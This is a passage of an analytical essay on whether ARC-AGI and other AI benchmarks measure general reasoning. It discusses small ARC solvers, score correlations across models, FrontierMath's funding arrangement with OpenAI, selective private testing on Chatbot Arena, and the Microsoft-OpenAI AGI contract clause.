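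It isn't clear that the recursion matters much, either. The model simplifies the brain-inspired Hierarchical Reasoning Model, whose designers claimed 41% on ARC-AGI-1 with 27 million weights. Social media discussions of the earlier model drew over 4 million views. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested it on hidden tasks, removed parts of it one at a time, and traced its performance to "an unexpected source". According to Jolicoeur-Martineau, training the model to revise its answer over several rounds raised accuracy from 19% to 39%, while the brain-inspired part, two networks running at different speeds, raised it only from 35.7% to 39%.

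mvakde then got 44% from a small transformer with no recursion, which took an hour and a half to train on one graphics card. When mvakde trained it on each puzzle separately, the score fell to 20%. More than half of the 44% therefore depended on learning from many related puzzles together, which is a form of practice.

CompressARC, which trains on a single puzzle, also scores 20%. It looks for the shortest description of the puzzle's grids. If a rule links the inputs to the outputs, stating the rule takes less space than listing every cell, so a network trained to find a short description may find the rule. Liao and Gu, in *ARC-AGI without pretraining*, wanted to know whether compression alone could produce intelligent behaviour. But CompressARC can't count, rotate or reflect shapes, or tell whether a shape is connected, according to a list that pona-a (2025) copied into an online discussion,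 also titled *ARC-AGI without pretraining*. It therefore solves a fifth of the tasks without counting or basic geometry, which are part of the core knowledge on which Chollet built the test.

In 2025 such systems had single-digit scores on the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, but in 2026 some scored higher. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a program that searches for short rules without a neural network and uses 30 seconds of CPU time per task. *ARCANA* (2026) describes a solver with 48 million weights, and Faisal mentions one with 76 million, trained from scratch.

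| System | Weights | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million, plus embeddings | 45% | 8% |
| AlexNot | none | not given | 13.3% |
| ARCANA | 48 million | not given | 32.5% |
| Model in Faisal's report | 76 million | not given | 35.7% |

The results come from different sets of tasks, so small differences mean little. ARC Prize lists a score of 36.5% on ARC-AGI-2 for Inkling, a general model that Thinking Machines released in July 2026. Someone who saw only the two scores would think Inkling and the 76-million-weight solver were about equally capable.

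How well an ARC-AGI score indicates wider ability depends on the kind of system that earned it. High marks in a school arithmetic test are fair evidence that a child will do well in other subjects, because children who are good at arithmetic tend to, but a pocket calculator would get full marks without knowing any history. The small solvers show that a system can score about a third on ARC-AGI-2 without general ability, but the score may still be informative when comparing general models with each other.

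### A low score for a capable model

The opposite mismatch appeared in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The same model solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory problem open since the 1970s. The conjecture is that every network without a bridge (a link whose removal would split the network) has a set of loops that together use each link exactly twice. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that, according to OpenAI, Sol also handled the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, by itself. He asks how such a model could do so badly at games that he could work out in a few minutes.

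The harness deleted Sol's reasoning after every move, which is part of the answer. Alberto also overestimates people when he writes that they reliably score above 90%, because OpenAI put the average tester at 48% on the public games.

Sol's failures are more informative than its score. Alberto relays the organisers' finding that the model almost always identified a game's basic mechanics but then failed to combine what it had learned into a long plan. He predicted that reaching 50% would require better supporting software rather than more intelligence. OpenAI's two memory settings soon raised Sol's score to 38.3% on the public games, so he was at least partly right.

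The organisers have a more favourable explanation for this kind of mismatch. In *ARC Prize 2025* they argue that reasoning models do well when their training covered the relevant knowledge and when they can check their answers. Mathematics has a large literature and proofs that can be checked, but the player of a new game without instructions has no body of knowledge to draw on and may get little feedback until it finishes a level. If this is right, Sol's low score reflected a real weakness that its mathematics didn't expose, and ARC-AGI-3 was a valid test of something narrower than general reasoning.

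The weakness didn't last long, as GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the same harness two months later. The organisers had expected AI models to need many more actions than people even after they could finish the games. But in its post on Astra, ARC Prize reports that the leading models generally play about as efficiently as a person once they understand how a game works.

Chollet wrote that failure on ARC-AGI-1 means a near-total inability to adapt. GPT-5.6 Sol isn't a direct counterexample, because it scored 97.5% on that test. But it would have been a serious mistake to conclude from its ARC-AGI-3 score that it could barely adapt.

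### Did ARC-AGI detect reasoning models first?

In late 2024, OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering. The *ARC-AGI-3* report makes the strongest claim for the benchmark, calling ARC-AGI-1 the only one at the time "to precisely identify the advent of frontier AI fluid reasoning".

These models stood out on other tests before they did on ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, scored only four points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary language model, on the semi-private tasks, and no higher on the public ones. The standard error of the four-point difference is about five points, so the two models could have been equally good. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, a contestant's account of the 2024 leaderboard, groups o1 with Claude as models that struggled with simple puzzles.

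Mathematics tests showed the change more clearly. OpenAI reported that September that GPT-4o solved about 10% of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, o1-preview 45% and the full o1 74%. The gap is too large to be chance, even though the exam has only 30 problems a year. In December, on the day OpenAI announced o3's ARC-AGI result, it reported that o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which no earlier model had scored above 2%.

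Other popular tests did fail to show the change, mainly because older models already scored so high on them. GPT-4o scored 88% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and o1 scored only about 92%.

There is better evidence that ARC-AGI-1 separated reasoning from model size. GPT-3 scored 0% on the public evaluation tasks in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 9% four years later, although companies had vastly increased the data and computing power they used for training. Over a similar period, scores on MATH, an older collection of competition problems, rose from about 5% for GPT-3 to 77% for GPT-4o. A larger model of the usual kind could have produced a jump on MATH, but a jump as large as o3's on ARC-AGI-1 was hard to explain that way, even though OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public puzzles. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* report, language models without the extra reasoning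 still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

mvakde interprets the same history differently. If the reasoning models had learned to reason in general, their skill should have carried over to ARC-AGI-2, where their scores collapsed in 2025. mvakde infers that companies raised their later scores by training on artificial ARC puzzles, and that the models learned to solve ARC puzzles instead of learning abstract reasoning. But harder puzzles alone could explain the collapse, and mvakde has no figures for how many artificial puzzles companies used.

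ARC-AGI-1 confirmed in December 2024 that something new had happened, about three months after other tests had shown it. The confirmation was still useful because the mathematics results left open whether the new models had only become better at mathematics, and o3's score on puzzles with no numbers or words made that less likely.

### Comparing scores across models

Correlating scores across many models is a more systematic check than looking at individual ones. ARC Prize's results page lists 38 releases from June to November 2026, of which 19 have scores on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. The rankings of these 19 on the two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.95.

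The page mixes scores from two harnesses, but this makes little difference to the ranking. Four models have known scores in both, and using their standard-harness scores lowers the correlation only to 0.83.

Among nine of the models, which came out within six weeks of each other in October and November, the correlation is still 0.88. So it doesn't seem to arise mainly because newer models tend to be better at everything, which could produce a correlation between almost any two tests.

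The correlation does get weaker among less capable models. For the ten that scored below 85% on ARC-AGI-2 it is 0.56, which could be chance in so small a group. A puzzle score is also a poor guide to how well a particular model will play the games. These four models are within about three points of each other on ARC-AGI-2:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
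| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.2% | 35.0% |

Argon scored 97.5% with a provider adapter and 49.8% without one, so the spread is wide in either case. One reason is that puzzle scores near the maximum do little to distinguish good models from excellent ones.

A high correlation between the two versions could mean that both measure general reasoning, but it could also arise because the same organisation designed them, both use coloured grids, and the companies that build the strongest models can also afford the most preparation for tests. A correlation with outside measures would be better evidence. One such measure is the research group Epoch AI's index of ability, which combines results from many benchmarks. A fair comparison would exclude ARC-AGI results from the index, so that the test is not partly compared with itself. It would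 also include models of different sizes released at about the same time, and report each company's results separately, in case some prepare for ARC-AGI more than others.

The organisers link higher scores to achievements outside the benchmark. The *ARC-AGI-3* report connects progress on the puzzles in 2025 to the success of coding tools like Claude Code and Codex. In their December 2026 results, the organisers added two mathematical proofs: OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier-Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. Faisal reports that they think these proofs drew on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3, which are finding goals, planning, remembering and exploring.

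This is plausible for coding, since a programmer also has to work out how an unfamiliar system behaves. But the evidence is that scores and abilities rose at the same time, when AI models were improving at nearly everything. The mathematical examples are weaker still, because GPT-5.6 Sol settled a famous conjecture while scoring 7.8% on the games. The organisers seem to think ARC-AGI-3 misses something important in research. They plan to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can come up with new ideas, which they don't think the existing versions require.

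### From the contest to the labs, and back

If ARC-AGI rewards general reasoning, some of the methods people invented to win it should have proved useful elsewhere. In 2024 ARC Prize gave its top paper prizes to three approaches: combining program-writing with direct prediction of the grid, test-time training, and searching latent program spaces. The last uses a neural network to represent possible programs as points in a numerical space, then searches for a point that fits the examples. Chollet, Knoop and their co-authors predicted that a neural network guiding a search for programs would do well on the benchmark.

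Test-time training doesn't seem to have spread to the large companies' products. The commercial systems in the organisers' reports adapt by reasoning at length and keeping notes, not by changing their weights for each puzzle. Cost is probably one reason, since a company can serve all its customers with one set of weights, whereas test-time training would require adjusting the weights separately for every task.

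The forecast about program search is harder to judge because the organisers use the term so broadly. *ARC Prize 2025* suggests that a model's written reasoning is itself a program in ordinary language. It argues that longer reasoning allows more exploring and checking, and cites an ARC-AGI-1 task that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning, while the related model Deep Think used 138,000. If all such reasoning counts as program search, the forecast was almost certain to come true.

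On a narrower definition, the forecast was still fairly accurate. When the organisers let GPT-6 Astra write and run code during the games, it built its own tools for each one. In a maze game with guards, according to ARC Prize, Astra first wrote a program to find its way around, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and a script that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. This is close to a neural network guiding a search for a program. But OpenAI had good reason to train its models to write code whether or not ARC Prize existed, so the forecast may have been right even if the contest influenced no one.

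There is clearer evidence that methods have moved from the labs into the contest. Frieder describes a top-ranked 2026 entry that runs an open language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, inside the software OpenAI built for its Codex coding agent. Each agent tests a guess about a game's rules with a short series of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files so that it can still read them after the earlier conversation is gone. The system doesn't adjust its weights on the test games, although one submission in each contest used weights that reinforcement learning had already improved.

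Tufa Labs' Duck also relies on a language model that writes code. Another winner in the June milestone contest shows each screen to Google's open model Gemma, which keeps notes on what it has learned. The entry's developer had added features for proposing several moves and choosing between them, but ARC Prize reports that they were all switched off in the best run.

Some of these methods work on both puzzles and games. Faisal reports that Fields Model and Tufa took the top two places in both 2026 contests. Frieder's system used the same runtime for both. Part of that success must be due to good engineers, who could have built two quite different systems. But a general coding agent that does well on both is better evidence of wider ability than a network that can only revise grids.

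The contestants probably owe much of their progress to companies that trained open models for ordinary software work. Trelis, in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, describes how two people spent three months getting models to write Python programs for ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and reached 1.67% on the semi-private tasks. Frieder's agents, which also write programs, later scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Frieder's engineering was far more elaborate, but open models had also become much better at programming by then.

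## Money and measurement in other AI tests

ARC Prize pays cash to teams that do well, but most AI tests offer no such prize. If companies behave similarly around other tests, the prize can't be the main reason for their behaviour. Three useful comparisons are FrontierMath, a mathematics test that OpenAI paid for; Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on public votes; and Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI, in which valuable rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

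### FrontierMath and its owner

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems written by mathematicians, in November 2024. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. The following month, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's support only after that, in a revised version of its paper.

Fortune (2025) reports that an Epoch AI contractor complained online that the mathematicians had not been told about OpenAI's funding. The complaint, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, says that Epoch AI had them sign confidentiality agreements and barred them from discussing the problems by email or writing them up in online editors. Many people assumed that no AI company would see the test.

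Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has the problems and the solutions, except for the solutions to 50 held-out problems.
- Epoch AI can test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.
- Epoch AI also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly as the sponsor. It asked before the November announcement and got permission shortly before OpenAI presented o3.

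Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. One of the mathematicians replied that even a written promise would be hard to check. Other readers pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems, by testing experimental models on them and keeping whatever changes raised the score. ARC-AGI contestants can do something similar with leaderboard scores, but they get a limited number of tries.

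FrontierMath's held-out problems were meant to settle whether OpenAI's access had inflated its scores. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that OpenAI would still own and see the questions. He is partly right, since a company could hire mathematicians to solve them. But any company that runs its own model receives the questions when someone tests it, as happens with ARC-AGI's semi-private tasks. FrontierMath is unusual because OpenAI gets the questions in advance and its competitors don't.

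Fifty problems are also too few to detect moderate inflation. For a model that scores about 25%, the difference between its scores on the 50 held-out problems and the other 250 has a standard error of nearly 7 points, so only a gap of about 13 points or more would be convincing.

When Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025, the model scored only about 10%. This isn't good evidence that OpenAI misused its access. As with o3's two ARC-AGI scores, too much changed between the tests to isolate the cause of the difference. The released o3 was a different model from the one in the demonstration, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that OpenAI ran the earlier test itself, on 180 problems rather than Epoch AI's 290.

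FrontierMath also had errors in many of its problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI's June 2026 update dealt with errors in 42% of the 350 problems, which include a harder set added in 2025. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. When the official answer to a problem is wrong, a model that solves it correctly loses the point. A model that had memorised the official answer would get the point, so Epoch AI could use the faulty problems to look for signs of memorisation.

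OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath. For a newer set of unsolved problems, Epoch AI offers to sell anyone access to the programs that check solutions, and promises all buyers the same access, according to its *FrontierMath* page. Epoch AI may depend less on such deals now. A reader of the original complaint estimated that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million, while Epoch AI lists a general grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

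### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Instead of fixed questions, it uses prompts from visitors. Each visitor reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that by April 2025 people were judging billions of dollars of investment by the resulting scores.

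Simply counting wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents. The Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a rating *R* and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their ratings. On the Arena's scale,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A program finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time. If model A leads model B by 100 points and B leads model C by 100, A should beat C about 76% of the time, even if no votes have compared A and C directly.

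The calculation assumes that each rating comes from a fair sample of results. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argue that the Arena let some companies break this assumption. A company could enter several unreleased versions of a model under false names and publish only the score it liked best. The researchers combined records of about two million votes and found 27 private versions from Meta in the months before it released Llama 4, ten from Google, and none from academic labs.

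Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say that Cohere's experience there prompted the study.

### How much private testing helps

If the ratings of identical versions of a model vary by chance with a standard deviation of *s*, the highest of ten ratings will be about 1.5*s* above the true rating on average, and the highest of 27 will be about 2*s* above it.

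Singh and colleagues simulated the effect but report it inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena's operators replied that these numbers came from a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. They put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would disappear as new votes came in.

A rough calculation supports the operators' estimate of how much luck can add to a rating. With 3,000 votes against equally good opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-rated of 50 identical versions would gain about 14 points by chance. A 14-point lead means winning 52% of the time instead of 50%.

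But even a small gain can change a model's rank when many models are close together. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. The operators correctly answered that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. A company that publishes only its best result still benefits from that noise.

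Companies also test versions that really differ. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them, though their margins of error also overlap. The operators argue that a good benchmark should help a company find its best model. This seems reasonable if the company then releases the version voters preferred, and if its competitors had the same opportunity. The operators say competitors did, and that the testing policy had been public since March 2024.

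Singh and colleagues also trained a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions in the style of the Arena. Without Arena data, the model won 23.5% of comparisons. When Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, it won 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. The Arena's operators pointed out that an AI model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the result may not carry over to human votes. Still, it suggests that a supply of new questions doesn't prevent overfitting, because a company can learn what sort of question to expect and what sort of answer wins.

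The largest companies had the most material to practise on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received about 30%.

### Llama 4 and the Arena's business

Meta announced an Arena rating of 1,417 for Llama 4 in April 2025, but the version it had entered wasn't the one developers could download. The news site Skila AI reports that the downloadable version ranked 32nd, not second.

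Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* also quotes him saying that the team used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder reports that he was leaving to launch his own startup, and he was generally critical of Meta in the interview. But his account fits the mismatch outsiders had already found.

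OpenAI's o3 preview also outscored the model it released to customers, though ARC Prize had labelled the preview as tuned. Nobody offered a cash prize for either result.

After the criticism, the Arena's operators promised to state that any company could test several versions. If a company tested more than ten at once, they would mark the published score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Singh and colleagues' first recommendation was to publish the score of every version, but the operators didn't promise to do that.

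The dispute didn't put investors off. In May 2025, weeks after the study appeared, the Arena's operators raised $100 million at a $600 million valuation, according to Bort's *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product* (2026). They raised another $150 million in January 2026 at a $1.7 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports a third round that October, of $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation.

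*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Arena was selling evaluations at a rate of $100 million a year. Its customers probably include companies whose models it ranks, which gives it a reason to keep them happy. It also has a reason to be accurate, because a ranking that nobody trusted would be hard to sell. ARC Prize faces a similar conflict because it accepts donations from AI labs, though it doesn't sell them a product.

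### AGI as a term in a contract

The agreements between Microsoft and OpenAI tied far more money to AGI than any benchmark prize has. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the terms from 2019, when OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights would end if OpenAI reached AGI, so the companies needed a way to tell when that had happened. OpenAI's public definition, based on economically valuable work, was too vague to settle a dispute.

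A 2023 agreement reportedly defined AGI by profit instead. OpenAI would reach AGI once it had systems that could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This threshold is measurable, but a company could reach it with a very popular product that had little general intelligence.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced a different procedure, in which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI said Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until AGI. Its licence for models and products would run until 2032 and cover models developed after AGI. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

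OpenAI also had to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives the share as 20%. If OpenAI's revenue were $20 billion a year, for example, the panel's verification would save it $4 billion a year. By comparison, ARC Prize's largest grand prize was $700,000.

The companies changed the terms again on April 27, 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a limit on the total. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, and Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies. He is probably right, although the full contract isn't public. When OpenAI's president spoke of an AGI era that September, the claim was still good publicity, but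 it apparently no longer affected what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

The published terms don't mention ARC-AGI or any other benchmark. The panel might have considered test scores as evidence, but the companies didn't announce any score that would count as AGI. OpenAI therefore had no known contractual reason to want a high ARC-AGI score, even while the clause was in force.

### Which incentives are peculiar to ARC-AGI

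| Case | Who pays for the test | Who sees the items | Who chooses which score is published | What a high score earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | founders, other donors and AI labs | everyone sees the public tasks; tested companies' servers receive the semi-private ones | ARC Prize for its leaderboard; companies for their advertising | publicity, and prizes for open entries that run offline |
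| FrontierMath | OpenAI, for the original 300 problems | Epoch AI; OpenAI for most of them | Epoch AI for its own tests; OpenAI for the o3 launch | publicity |
| Chatbot Arena | investors and customers | visitors who write prompts; companies whose models answer them | the company, by choosing which version to release | publicity and perhaps investment |
| AGI under the October 2025 agreement | not announced | there were no set items | OpenAI could declare AGI; a panel had to verify it | an end to revenue sharing and to Microsoft's exclusive rights |

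Companies advertise their most flattering result whether or not there is a prize, as Meta did with Llama 4 and OpenAI did when it compared GPT-6 Astra's score in one harness with older models' scores in another. Keeping the test questions more secret wouldn't have prevented either, because neither company needed to see them beforehand. Requiring companies to publish the score of the version they sell, and to state the test conditions, would address the problem more directly.

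ARC-AGI is unusual in its cash prizes and its publication rule. The prizes give students and small teams a reason to take part. FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena offer small teams much less, but large companies took both seriously. The prizes therefore seem to explain the thousands of contest teams better than they explain why OpenAI or Google reports a score.

FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena aren't a random sample of AI tests. Both are well documented partly because someone found a problem and complained, while a test that companies used fairly would attract less notice. These cases show that privileged access and selective reporting can occur without a prize, but not how common these practices are or how many points they usually add. The AGI clause is weaker evidence about benchmarks because it involved a verdict, not a score. To find out how common selective reporting is, researchers could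 take every benchmark score advertised in a year's model launches and repeat the tests on the versions customers can use.
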